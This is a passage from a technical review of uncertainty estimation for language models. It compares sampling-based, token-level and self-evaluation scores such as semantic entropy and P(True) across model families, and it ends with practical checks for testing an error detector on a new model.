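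Even where the answers varied, semantic entropy was only slightly better than guessing. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions that many people state with confidence, so a model can learn a wrong answer as firmly as a right one. Nakkiran and colleagues expected their theory not to hold on this dataset for a similar reason. Label errors may also lower all the scores, because the 3-billion-parameter model Liu used to judge the answers agreed with labels derived from the benchmark's reference answers 77 per cent of the time.

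*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Tan and colleagues in which semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on self-consistent errors and 0.88 on other errors. An error counted as self-consistent if all fifteen samples gave the same wrong answer, so these errors have zero entropy by definition. They can never score above a right answer, which means the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. It would be 0.46 if about 8 per cent of the right answers showed some disagreement. The result is therefore less damaging than it looks. It confirms that sampling can't catch a repeated error, but its practical importance depends on how common such errors are.

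### Ways to recover a signal

If a model's sampled answers don't disagree, a better method of grouping them can't reveal uncertainty. When Liu replaced a 70-million-parameter entailment classifier with one six times as large, the AUROC on TruthfulQA rose only from 0.501 to 0.511. SINdex, which also measures how similar the answers within each group are, scored 0.451, whereas its developers had reported 0.82 to 0.94 with Llama 2 and Mistral models. Liu attributes the gap to lost variation, but the earlier results also came from different datasets.

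Token entropy takes less compute because it needs only one answer. Among the three Mistral versions, the SFT model kept 90 per cent of the base model's average token entropy and the DPO model kept 66 per cent. On GSM8K, the highest token entropy in Qwen3-14B's answer had an AUROC of 0.724. When the model answered only the half of the problems on which this entropy was lowest, its accuracy rose from 84.4 to 93.2 per cent. Answer length did better, with an AUROC of 0.849 and an accuracy of 96.0 per cent.

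Token entropy doesn't transfer reliably between models either. In one of Liu's comparisons on TruthfulQA, its AUROC was 0.622 for LLaMA-3.2-3B, 0.537 for Qwen3-4B and 0.490 for Qwen3-14B. In half of the question categories, token entropy tended to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones.

*Semantic Energy* (2025) uses logits to address the failures of semantic entropy. Converting logits into probabilities discards their overall level. Two tokens with logits of 12 and 10 get the same probabilities as two with logits of 2 and 0, so no score based on probabilities can distinguish them. According to Liu, the energy score improves on semantic entropy by about 13 per cent when all answers fall into one group, which would raise the AUROC from 0.500 to about 0.565.

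Scores derived from logits don't have to rank single-group questions in the same order, although Liu also argues that they must and that token entropy could therefore stand in for the energy score. Two answers whose chosen token has a probability of 0.5 can differ in entropy, which is 1 bit if the remaining probability goes to one other token and more if it is spread over several.

Prompting can also restore some variety. Verbalized Sampling prompts a model to list several responses with their probabilities, and Liu reports that it recovers 66.8 per cent of the base model's diversity without retraining. This may not improve uncertainty estimates. If a model also lists alternatives to answers it knows well, the extra variety does not indicate uncertainty.

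Developers can also change the training itself, though this doesn't help someone who has to use a model as it is. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) combines the consistency and correctness of each sampled answer in the training signal. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) fine-tunes models for diversity so that semantic entropy has more variation to measure.

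### Reasoning models

Models trained to reason at length before answering might repeat their errors even more often. Althoubi tested this with Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a reasoning phase. Comparing the two modes keeps the weights fixed, unlike comparing different models. Althoubi sampled eight answers per problem on five benchmarks of mathematics and multiple-choice questions.

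To measure how concentrated the errors were, Althoubi calculated the chance that two different wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are identical. If there are n wrong answers, and nₐ of them give the particular answer a, this chance is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

For example, six wrong answers that split four to two give C = (12 + 2) / 30 = 0.47. The table compares C with the AUROC of agreement, where agreement is the share of samples that give the same answer.

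| Measure | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that wrong answers match, MATH-500 | 8B | 0.379 | 0.509 |
| | 32B | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AUROC of agreement, MATH-500 | 8B | 0.952 | 0.918 |
| | 32B | 0.956 | 0.939 |
| AUROC of agreement, other four benchmarks | 8B | 0.869 | 0.805 |
| | 32B | 0.893 | 0.830 |

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten combinations of model size and benchmark. Since the models make fewer mistakes when they reason, Althoubi also repeated the comparison using only problems on which a model made at least two errors in each mode. The pattern was the same in all nine combinations with enough data.

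Yet agreement between samples still ranked answers well, because samples agreed even more on right answers than on wrong ones. The Qwen3 family also lost the most variety in Liu's character-overlap results, so a high single-cluster rate on TruthfulQA doesn't mean sampling will fail on the same family elsewhere.

Token-level scores did worse than sampling. Althoubi combined six signals in a linear model that predicted whether an answer was right. For the 8B model, the weight on the log-probability of the answer tokens was positive with reasoning off and negative with it on. The reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it, so a high probability may only reflect that earlier choice. For a single model, the AUROC of answer-token entropy ranged from 0.389 to 0.803 across benchmarks, while the entropy of the sampled answers had average AUROCs of 0.828 to 0.879 across models. Liu found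 the opposite on TruthfulQA, where token entropy did better than sampling.

Differences between models can also come from the questions. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions with four options, agreement had an AUROC of 0.605 for Gemma-3-12B. The model was right 38.6 per cent of the time, not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Althoubi calculates that 53 per cent of its right answers were lucky guesses, which no score based on the model's outputs can distinguish from unlucky ones. Even a perfect detector would therefore have an AUROC of only 0.47 × 1 + 0.53 × 0.5 = 0.735.

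Guessing can't explain every gap between models. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) measured the AUROC of agreement among eight samples for three reasoning models.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro mathematics | AIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.597 | 0.741 | 0.880 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.759 | 0.752 | 0.924 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.767 | 0.834 | 0.897 |

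The AIME figures are imprecise because that set contains only 60 problems. On GSM8K, Qwen3-30B-A3B was far behind the other two models. Its AUROC rose by less than 0.03 from two samples to eight, while theirs rose by about 0.1.

DeepSeek-R1-8B is an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on reasoning produced by its larger R1 model. Del and colleagues sampled both Qwen-based models at the same temperature, so the sampling settings don't explain why sampling worked better on one than on the other despite their shared origin. Post-training may explain it, although the models also differ in size and architecture.

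A single chain of reasoning can also help predict whether an answer is right. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) measures how uncertain the model is about its final answer after each step. Chains in which this uncertainty fell at every step were more often right. Keeping only those chains raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points and left 73.7 per cent of the questions answered. The total fall in uncertainty barely predicted whether the answer was right.

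The largest gains in Del and colleagues' experiments came from averaging two measures, the agreement among sampled answers and the confidence the model states in its answer. With two samples, this combination had an average AUROC of 0.842 in mathematics, compared with 0.794 for agreement alone with eight samples. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on GSM8K, the corresponding figures were 0.737 and 0.597.

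## Self-evaluation: asking a model whether its answer is right

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, sampling more answers can't reveal the error. Asking the model whether its answer is right might, because recognising a wrong answer can be easier than producing a right one. Self-evaluation doesn't depend on how a model responds to hints or on variety among its samples, but the model must be able to judge answers and report its judgement, and model families differ widely in both abilities.

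### Three ways to ask

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, introduced a score called P(True). The prompt gives a question, a proposed answer and two options, "(A) True" and "(B) False", and ends where the model would choose between them. For example, it might ask which country Vänern is in and propose "Norway". The tester doesn't let the model write anything, but reads the logits of the two options and computes

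P(True) = 1 / (1 + e^−(logit of True − logit of False))

Logits of 3 for True and 1 for False give a P(True) of 0.88. Some versions use the words "True" and "False" instead of letters. A vocabulary may contain several tokens for one word, such as versions with and without a leading space, so *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) first adds up the probabilities of the common variants.

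The second method needs only the model's text output, so it also works on models whose probabilities are hidden. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) prompt the model for a short explanation, the letter of its answer and a confidence from 0 to 100, then use a script to extract the confidence.

The third method trains the model on graded answers. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". They trained an extra output on the network to predict the probability of "I know" from the question alone, and called this probability P(IK). *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) instead trained a model to write its confidence as a number or a phrase.

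Both P(True) and stated confidence can handle questions with several right answers. A model asked to name a desert animal may give "camel" a probability of only one in eight and still rate it as almost certainly correct. In principle, self-evaluation can therefore distinguish a question with many right answers from one the model lacks the knowledge to answer, whereas entropy is often high in both cases.

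### The original results

Kadavath and colleagues tested four base models with 0.8, 3, 12 and 52 billion parameters, each trained on 850 billion tokens. The models answered trivia questions, completed stories, did arithmetic and school mathematics, and wrote Python functions. Larger models were almost always better at evaluating their own answers. For the 52-billion-parameter model, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall.

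The best results came from prompts with 20 worked examples of the judging task. Without examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Adding examples improved calibration but had little effect on the AUROC, so a lack of examples does not obviously explain why a newer model ranks its answers at random.

Self-evaluation also improved when the prompt listed five answers the model had sampled and then asked whether one of them was right. The gain was significant on every short-answer task but smaller for code and worked mathematics. This version partly turns self-evaluation into consistency sampling, because four samples of "Sweden" are evidence against "Norway".

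### P(True) on open-weight models

Phalod ran P(True) without worked examples on five open-weight models, using the science questions of ARC-Challenge and a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Each test took the option with the model's highest average log-probability per token, then asked the same model whether that option was correct. The table compares AUROCs for P(True) with those for the chosen option's probability, calculated from the same log-probability averages.

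| Model | ARC, option probability | ARC, P(True) | TruthfulQA, option probability | TruthfulQA, P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.548 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.608 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.494 |

On ARC, P(True) worked very well for Qwen2.5-7B but was useless for a DeepSeek model of similar size. Ou and colleagues' P(True) results on TriviaQA show a similar difference between a Qwen and a Llama model.

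The way the program chose answers may make P(True) look better than it is. Averaging per token can select an option that the model would never have written itself, and such an option is easier for the model to reject than its own mistake. Using the total log-probability instead gave a much stronger baseline, with an AUROC of 0.753 for Qwen2.5-7B on ARC and 0.742 on TruthfulQA. These figures aren't strictly comparable with the others, because the total sometimes selects a different answer, but they suggest that a user should try the total before running the model a second time. With its error rate capped at 10 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B could answer 11.8 per cent of the TruthfulQA questions using the total and 0.3 per cent using P(True). On ARC, P(True) was better, at 46.3 per cent against 33.4 per cent.

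### Models that are too weak to judge

A model that doesn't know enough to answer a question often doesn't know enough to judge an answer. TinyLlama and the DeepSeek model chose the right option on only 28 per cent of the ARC questions, barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four. If they were guessing on nearly every question, even a perfect detector of guessing would reach an AUROC of only about 0.57, because some guesses are right. Their ARC results are therefore weak evidence about self-evaluation. The DeepSeek model's failure on TruthfulQA is more informative, because the model answered 40 per cent of those questions correctly and the option probability predicted which answers were right.

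Tao and colleagues studied 80 models, including post-trained models of similar size that can be compared with each other. They used MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 exam questions, most with ten options. Token probability here means the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response.

| Model | Accuracy | AUROC, stated percentage | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|
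| Qwen3-8B | 58.7% | 0.712 | 0.572 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.9% | 0.599 | 0.539 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47.0% | 0.546 | 0.547 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 26.3% | 0.495 | 0.486 |

Accuracy explains part of this pattern but not all of it. Llama-3.1-70B had an accuracy of 61.0 per cent, slightly higher than Qwen3-8B's, yet its stated percentage had an AUROC of only 0.638. The models also date from different years, and their post-training differs as much as their pretraining.

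Within a family, size helps most among the smaller models. The stated percentage scored 0.526 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.712 for Qwen3-8B and 0.689 for Qwen3-32B. In Phalod's results on ARC, P(True) improved by 0.12 from the smaller to the larger Qwen2.5 model while the option probability did not improve, so the larger model was evidently better at judging answers, not just at ranking options.

### Answer-word bias and prompt format

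A model may prefer one answer word regardless of the question. For example, when Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", even their largest model chose that option too rarely, and worked examples did not correct this.

A constant preference for "True" would spoil calibration but not ranking. Suppose the logit of "True" is 2 higher than that of "False" for one answer and equal to it for another, which gives scores of 0.88 and 0.50. If a bias adds 3 to both differences, the scores become 0.99 and 0.95, but the order stays the same. This could explain why Ou and colleagues found good ranking but poor calibration for Qwen3-4B on TriviaQA.

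Bias can explain an AUROC near 0.5 only if it varies from question to question. TinyLlama's AUROC of 0.363 on TruthfulQA needs a stronger explanation, because the model tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. A weak model may favour the misconceptions in TruthfulQA because they are familiar. Reversing the scores wouldn't fix the test, since it would give an AUROC of 0.637 on TruthfulQA but only 0.475 on ARC.

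Prompt wording is one source of variation. Phalod also tried a version that asked the model to audit the answer. On ARC, no model's AUROC changed by more than 0.026. On TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 0.548 to 0.620, so whether P(True) beat the option probability depended on the wording. Qwen2.5-7B hardly changed on either dataset. With only two prompts, we can't tell how much a better prompt might help the weaker models.

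An answer's token probability is also sensitive to format. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and changed only the text before the answer when measuring token probability. Across five open models and four datasets, this shifted the difference in AUROC between the two scores by 0.189, more than the average difference of 0.145. A study can therefore make stated confidence look better or worse than token probability without changing the model or its answers.

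### Post-training and habitual confidence

Models asked to state their confidence as a percentage tend to write the same few high numbers, a problem that P(True) largely avoids. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work by Cacioli in which instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90 per cent of the time. Their stated confidence was close to useless for ranking, although probes on the same questions scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

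The loss comes mostly from ties. Suppose a model gives a confidence of 100 per cent for 95 per cent of its right answers and 85 per cent of its wrong ones, and the same lower confidence for all the rest. Its AUROC is 0.55, because about four in five right-wrong pairs tie at 100.

Tao and colleagues' figures suggest that large models state about the same average confidence as small ones, roughly 0.9. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. That sum is 0.91 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.93 for Qwen3-32B, and 0.90 or 0.91 for the four Qwen3 sizes listed between them. It is 0.90 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.92 for Gemma 2B, which answered only 15 per cent of the questions correctly. Larger models were better calibrated mainly because their accuracy was higher while their stated confidence was almost unchanged.

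The evidence is mixed on whether post-training makes self-evaluation less reliable, as it might if raters prefer answers that sound sure. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human preferences was badly miscalibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests. With two options, that division turns a probability of 0.99 into 0.86 and keeps the scores in the same order. By contrast, Tao and colleagues found that post-trained Qwen3 models had better calibration and higher AUROCs than the base versions, for both stated confidence and token probability.

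Nakkiran and colleagues found base models better calibrated than post-trained ones, but they measured calibration by how often sampled answers agreed. A base model's answers can agree more often when they are likely to be right, even if the model can't follow an instruction to rate one. Post-training teaches the model to follow that instruction, and may also teach it which ratings sound appropriate. None of these experiments isolates the effect of rewarding confident wording, so we don't know how much it contributes to the problem.

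One remedy is to have the model rate the alternatives too. DiNCo, which Wang and Zhang (2026) describe in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, divides the confidence in an answer by the total confidence in that answer and its alternatives, if the total exceeds 1. If a model gives "Sweden" 0.9, "Norway" 0.8 and "Finland" 0.7, the adjusted confidence in Sweden is 0.9 / 2.4 = 0.38. If the model had given the alternatives 0.05 each, the confidence in Sweden would have stayed at 0.9. The full method also gives less weight to candidates that duplicate one another or don't contradict the answer, and averages the result with the agreement among samples.

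### Reasoning before the rating

A model that reasons first may detect a mistake before it states its confidence. Tao and colleagues found that Qwen3 models gave better uncertainty estimates with reasoning switched on, at every size they compared. Averaged over all the models in their study, reasoning improved calibration markedly and AUROC modestly.

Much of the gain in calibration again seems to come from higher accuracy. DeepSeek's reasoning model had a calibration error of 0.055, against 0.112 for its standard chat model, but the average stated confidence implied by these figures was 0.90 for both. The AUROC rose only from 0.757 to 0.776.

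Some reasoning models remained poor judges of their answers. Phi-4-reasoning had a low calibration error of 0.075 but an AUROC of 0.578. Its accuracy of 91.5 per cent was the highest among the models listed alongside it, but this may be partly an artefact of excluding responses. Tao and colleagues dropped an average of 17 per cent of responses because the script couldn't extract an answer and a confidence from them, and reasoning models often ran out of tokens before answering. If they ran out mostly on hard questions, the remaining questions were easier than the full set.

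Reading P(True) from the next token prevents a reasoning model from first reasoning about the proposed answer. That may have contributed to the failure of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which was trained on another model's long chains of reasoning. Repeating Phalod's test after letting the model reason about each answer would show whether the failure comes from the model or from how the test measures P(True).

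*SELFDOUBT* (2026) scores a response by the ratio of hedging to checking in its reasoning. The score's AUROC rose from 0.775 on Qwen3-4B to 0.841 on gpt-oss-120b. The AUROC of stated confidence also generally rose with model size, but on small models it was noticeably lower than SELFDOUBT's. Semantic entropy improved less steadily with size.

### How the ranking of methods changes

On Qwen3 models, Tao and colleagues compared single-response scores with agreement between the answer and ten further samples. They also told each model to hedge its wording when unsure, and used Llama 4 Maverick to convert that wording into a confidence score. All figures are AUROCs on MMLU-Pro for post-trained models.

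| Size | Stated percentage | Token probability | Hedging | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.526 | 0.570 | 0.763 | 0.628 |
| 1.7B | 0.584 | 0.616 | 0.778 | 0.698 |
| 4B | 0.691 | 0.654 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| 8B | 0.712 | 0.572 | 0.732 | 0.734 |
| 14B | 0.704 | 0.700 | 0.723 | 0.768 |
| 32B | 0.689 | 0.688 | 0.705 | 0.817 |

Agreement between sampled answers beat the stated percentage at every model size. Tao and colleagues call the AUROC gain from sampling relatively marginal, which is a fair description at 8 billion parameters but not at 32 billion, where the gain was 0.128. Token probability beat the stated percentage only in the two smallest models.

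Small models' high scores for hedging partly reflect failure to follow instructions, so they don't show that these models express doubt well. Tao and colleagues explain that small models often ignored the instructions, that the judge rated such responses as uncertain, and that many of those responses were also wrong. That signal would help much less on a model that always follows instructions.

The reliability of token probability also varies between families. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of the answer token on MMLU-Pro and found AUROCs of 0.52 for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, 0.58 for Phi-4, 0.70 for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.77 for a 72-billion-parameter one. The smaller Qwen model thus outperformed the Mistral model, which is 16 times its size. Anyone who replaces self-evaluation with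 token probability still has to test it on each family.

Changing the task can reverse the ranking of methods within a single model. Kang and colleagues tested LLaMA-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA and GSM8K. The methods they report include LARS, a separate scoring model trained on graded answers, and Multi-LLM Collab, which uses other language models.

| Method | LLaMA, TriviaQA | LLaMA, GSM8K | GPT, TriviaQA | GPT, GSM8K |
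|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.727 | 0.654 | 0.772 | 0.833 |
| Stated percentage | 0.759 | 0.579 | 0.836 | 0.652 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.799 | 0.699 | 0.813 | 0.735 |
| LARS | 0.861 | 0.834 | 0.852 | 0.840 |
| Multi-LLM Collab | 0.632 | 0.689 | 0.778 | 0.933 |

For both LLaMA and GPT-4o-mini, the stated percentage worked better than P(True) on trivia, and P(True) worked better on mathematics. Semantic entropy beat both forms of self-evaluation on LLaMA, but on GPT-4o-mini the better form for each task beat semantic entropy. The best method without training therefore depended on both the model and the task. On written biographies, the stated percentage did best of all the methods for both models, with 0.698 and 0.717.

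Calibration again gives a different order from AUROC. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), language models marked students' answers. gpt-oss-120b's reported confidence had the lowest average calibration error, 0.100, but the highest AUROC, 0.728, came from the token probability of an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on one dataset. The scores were also bunched together, with about 86 per cent of the reported confidences and token probabilities above 0.8. Sampling would not have avoided ties, because all five samples agreed in 89.5 per cent of cases.

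Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's text, on two Qwen3 models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. No method was best in every case. On questions without fixed options, the methods that worked well included averaging the model's stated confidence over several samples, making it compare candidate answers, and combining different signals. Averaging helps to break ties, because five ratings that are each 90 or 100 per cent can have six different means. These comparisons don't include the strongest models of late 2026, and they give no reason to expect that the methods would rank the same on those models.

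### Training on graded answers

Fine-tuning can teach a model to predict its own errors, but this ability transfers only partly to new tasks. Kadavath and colleagues trained their 52-billion-parameter model to predict P(IK), once on TriviaQA alone and once on TriviaQA, arithmetic, story completion and Python together. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether more than half of the model's sampled answers would be right.

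| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 |

GSM8K is the fairest test of transfer, since neither version was trained on it. More varied training improved performance on GSM8K, but it stayed well below performance on familiar tasks. Calibration transferred worse than ranking did. On story completion, the version trained only on trivia gave uniformly low scores.

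P(IK) responded to new information in the prompt, as a measure of missing knowledge should, without any training to do so. For a question about which state established a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it was 18 per cent. It rose to 78 per cent when the prompt included an encyclopedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame.

LARS is a model trained on graded answers that uses the question, the answer and the token probabilities to predict whether the answer is correct. On the open-weight model LLaMA-3-8B, it beat P(True) by 0.134 on TriviaQA and 0.180 on GSM8K, but by only 0.007 on biographies. These results show that correctness is predictable from those inputs, but because LARS is a separate model, they don't show that LLaMA has learned to judge itself.

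Reinforcement learning can also reward calibrated confidence. A reward for right answers alone gives a model no reason to admit doubt. One alternative is to subtract a penalty based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated confidence c and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability p, the expected penalty is

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c²

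The average penalty is smallest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is right. If p is 0.6, the average penalty is 0.40 for stating 1.0 and 0.24 for stating 0.6. A model can also lower its penalty by telling apart questions with different values of p. If p is 0.9 for half the questions and 0.3 for the rest, always stating 0.6 is perfectly calibrated and gives an average penalty of 0.24, but stating 0.9 for the first half and 0.3 for the second reduces it to 0.15. This incentive doesn't guarantee that a model can learn to tell the questions apart, or that the ability will transfer to subjects outside the training data.

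Another approach, which requires no graded answers, is to train a model to state how often its own samples agree. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* tried this on Gemma 3 4B. The planned experiment failed, and the variant that worked was devised only after the results were known, so its success needs to be repeated on other models. Even when the training works, it inherits a weakness of sample agreement, because a model that always repeats a wrong answer is trained to state full confidence in it.

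### Judgement by another model

A model might judge its own answers better than an outsider can, because it has access to whatever made it unsure. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same architecture but different pretraining data. They compared the models' P(IK), the probability each assigned to knowing the answer. On trivia questions that only A answered correctly, the average P(IK) was 0.463 for A and 0.409 for B. On questions that only B answered correctly, it was 0.408 for A and 0.477 for B. P(IK) therefore partly reflects a model's own knowledge, but the differences are small, and it seems to measure mostly how hard a question is for any model.

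Other evidence also suggests that a second model helps. Kadavath and colleagues found that judges of every size could classify answers from smaller models more easily. Kang and colleagues found that Multi-LLM Collab beat P(True) on five of six combinations of model and task, by up to 0.100. The exception was LLaMA-3-8B on TriviaQA, where it was 0.095 worse. Wang and Zhang cite work by Xue and colleagues in which even a weaker model added useful information when the test compared its answer with the original one. Two models with different training are less likely to share a misconception.

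Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, tested answers to questions about a supplied text. Asking a language model whether the text supported the answer gave AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.66 for Mistral-7B's answers but only 0.51 to 0.55 for Qwen2.5-7B's. MiniCheck, a small model trained to check whether a text supports a claim, did better on eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The paper doesn't make clear whether the language model was judging its own answers, so the difference may reflect training for the task more than self-judgement.

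An outside judge may also detect errors without measuring the first model's uncertainty. In Tao and colleagues' study, Llama 4 Maverick was supposed to rate only how sure a response sounded, but it saw the question and could often have worked out the answer. On Gemma-3-1B, the judge's ratings scored 0.754, while the model's own stated percentages scored 0.513. This advantage disappeared for strong models. The stated percentages matched the judge's ratings on GPT-4.1, at 0.748 each, and beat them on DeepSeek's reasoning model, at 0.776 against 0.741. We would expect this pattern if the judge were partly using its own knowledge.

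Separating self-knowledge from skill at judging requires two models, each judging both itself and the other. Kadavath and colleagues trained each of two models, A and B, to predict its own results and the other's. On A's results, both models had an AUROC of 0.863. On B's, B scored 0.872 and A scored 0.846. Averaged over both sets of results, the model predicting its own results scored about 0.013 higher than the other model, a far smaller gap than the differences between families in the other experiments.

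## Testing a detector before using it on a new model

No behavioural test in the published comparisons works on every model family, so success on one model is only a reason to try the test on another. The easiest checks need no answer key and can quickly rule a test out, but showing that a test works requires labelled answers from the task it will be used for.

### Do hints about facts and open choices have different effects?

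The copying test works only if the model copies a hint more readily when it lacks a fact than when many answers are acceptable. A tester can check this with two lists of unfinished sentences. Completing a sentence on the first list requires a fact the model can't know, such as the country of an invented lake. Sentences on the second list have many acceptable endings, as in "A good colour for a kitchen is ...". For each sentence, the tester measures the probability of a plausible ending, puts that ending in the prompt as a hint and measures its probability again. The entropy of the model's predictions before the hint should be similar for both lists, because a hint can't lower an entropy that is already near zero.

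The average results might look like these invented ones.

| Model | Probability of the hint, missing facts | Probability of the hint, open choices | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.35 | Copies selectively |
| B | 0.97 | 0.95 | Copies almost everything |
| C | 0.25 | 0.22 | Hardly responds to hints |

Only model A is clearly worth testing further. Scores from the two lists can overlap a lot even when their averages differ, so the tester should also run the full copying test on both lists and compute the AUROC between them. This requires no labelling, because the tester already knows which list each sentence came from.

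A third list should pair well-known facts with false hints. If a model correctly says that Lake Vänern is in Sweden but changes its answer when given the hint "Norway", the test will wrongly classify that fact as unknown to the model.

Invented lakes are imperfect stand-ins for missing facts, because a post-trained model may reply that it has never heard of the place. Events from after the training data ends avoid this problem. Both lists are also cleaner than real text, so passing this check is much weaker evidence than failing it.

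### Does the prompt format change the result?

Software often adds or drops a beginning-of-document token automatically, so the tester should inspect the tokens that reach the model. The tester should then run the same sentences with the usual separator, without it, and in the chat format that users will see. On LLaMA, removing the separators erased the copying test's advantage over plain entropy. In a chat format, the hint can appear as the user's words or as the model's own earlier answer, and the model may respond differently to the two.

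Other tests can also depend on the prompt. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) tested 19 methods on Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini with altered prompts. Adding typos or earlier conversation made little difference to most methods. But telling the model to be confident and avoid hesitation made the scores worse at ranking answers, especially scores based on GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities. Methods that compare several sampled answers were less affected.

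Measuring that loss requires labels, but a tester can look for early signs of it without them, for example by scoring the same answers under two equally reasonable wordings of the prompt and comparing the rankings. If the rankings differ a lot, the scores depend heavily on the wording, and at least one ranking must be poor.

### Do the scores vary enough?

For consistency sampling, the quickest check is the single-cluster rate, which is how often all the sampled answers to a question agree. Liu points out that measuring it requires no correctness labels. Sampling ten answers to each of 100 typical questions gives a rough estimate. The tester should group the answers in at least two ways, because the grouping method greatly changed the rates Liu measured.

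A high rate is a warning, but it doesn't prove that sampling will fail. Let a be the share of correctly answered questions on which all the samples agree, and b the same share for wrongly answered ones. Even if disagreement ranks all the other questions perfectly, the AUROC can't exceed

1 − b + ab/2

The table applies this to two invented models. Each answers 75 per cent of questions correctly and has a single-cluster rate of 80 per cent.

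| Full agreement when right (a) | Full agreement when wrong (b) | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 0.52 |
| 95% | 35% | 0.82 |

Sampling would be almost useless on the first model but could work well on the second. To tell which case applies, the tester can take a few dozen questions on which all samples agree and check the answers. If the error rate is about as high as on the other questions, agreement is little evidence that an answer is correct.

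For self-evaluation, the tester should count how often the most common rating occurs, because ties weaken the ranking. The tester can also check whether the model rejects obviously wrong answers by pairing each question with the answer to a different question of the same kind, such as "Brazil" for the location of Vänern. A model that rates these swapped answers as highly as its own can't judge answers at all. This test is easier than catching the model's own mistakes, which are usually more plausible.

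### Labelled answers from the intended task

A detector that passes these checks still has to predict errors on the task it is meant for. The tester needs a set of typical questions, the model's answers to them and a grade for each answer. The tester should then compare the detector with plain entropy on the same answers. The comparison should also include answer length, because it beat token entropy in Liu's results on school mathematics.

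A detector's measured performance depends partly on how answers are graded. Liang and colleagues note that some papers require an exact match and others accept any answer with the same meaning, yet their results appear side by side. When Liu graded a Qwen model's TruthfulQA answers by word overlap, 25.9 per cent counted as correct. With a language model as the judge, 54.6 per cent did, and the AUROC of token entropy rose from 0.571 to 0.599. A tester who grades automatically should check some of the grades by hand.

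Mixing several tasks can make a useless detector look good. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) shows this with RAGTruth, a set of model responses based on supplied documents or data. Llama 2 7B made unsupported statements in 86 per cent of its descriptions of structured data, 52 per cent of its answers to questions and 46 per cent of its summaries. A rule that flagged every description of structured data, without using the text of the response, had an AUROC of 0.71.

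ReDeEP, a leading detector that reads the model's internal activity, scored an AUROC of 0.73 on the same mixture, but only 0.40, 0.64 and 0.58 within the three tasks. Most of its apparent skill therefore came from telling the tasks apart. A tester should compute the AUROC separately for each kind of question, especially if error rates differ between them.

### How many labelled answers are enough?

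An AUROC from a small sample can be far from the true value. Hanley and McNeil published a widely used formula for its standard error in 1982. For an AUROC of A, with n₁ positive cases (here, wrong answers) and n₀ negative ones, the standard error is the square root of

[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A).

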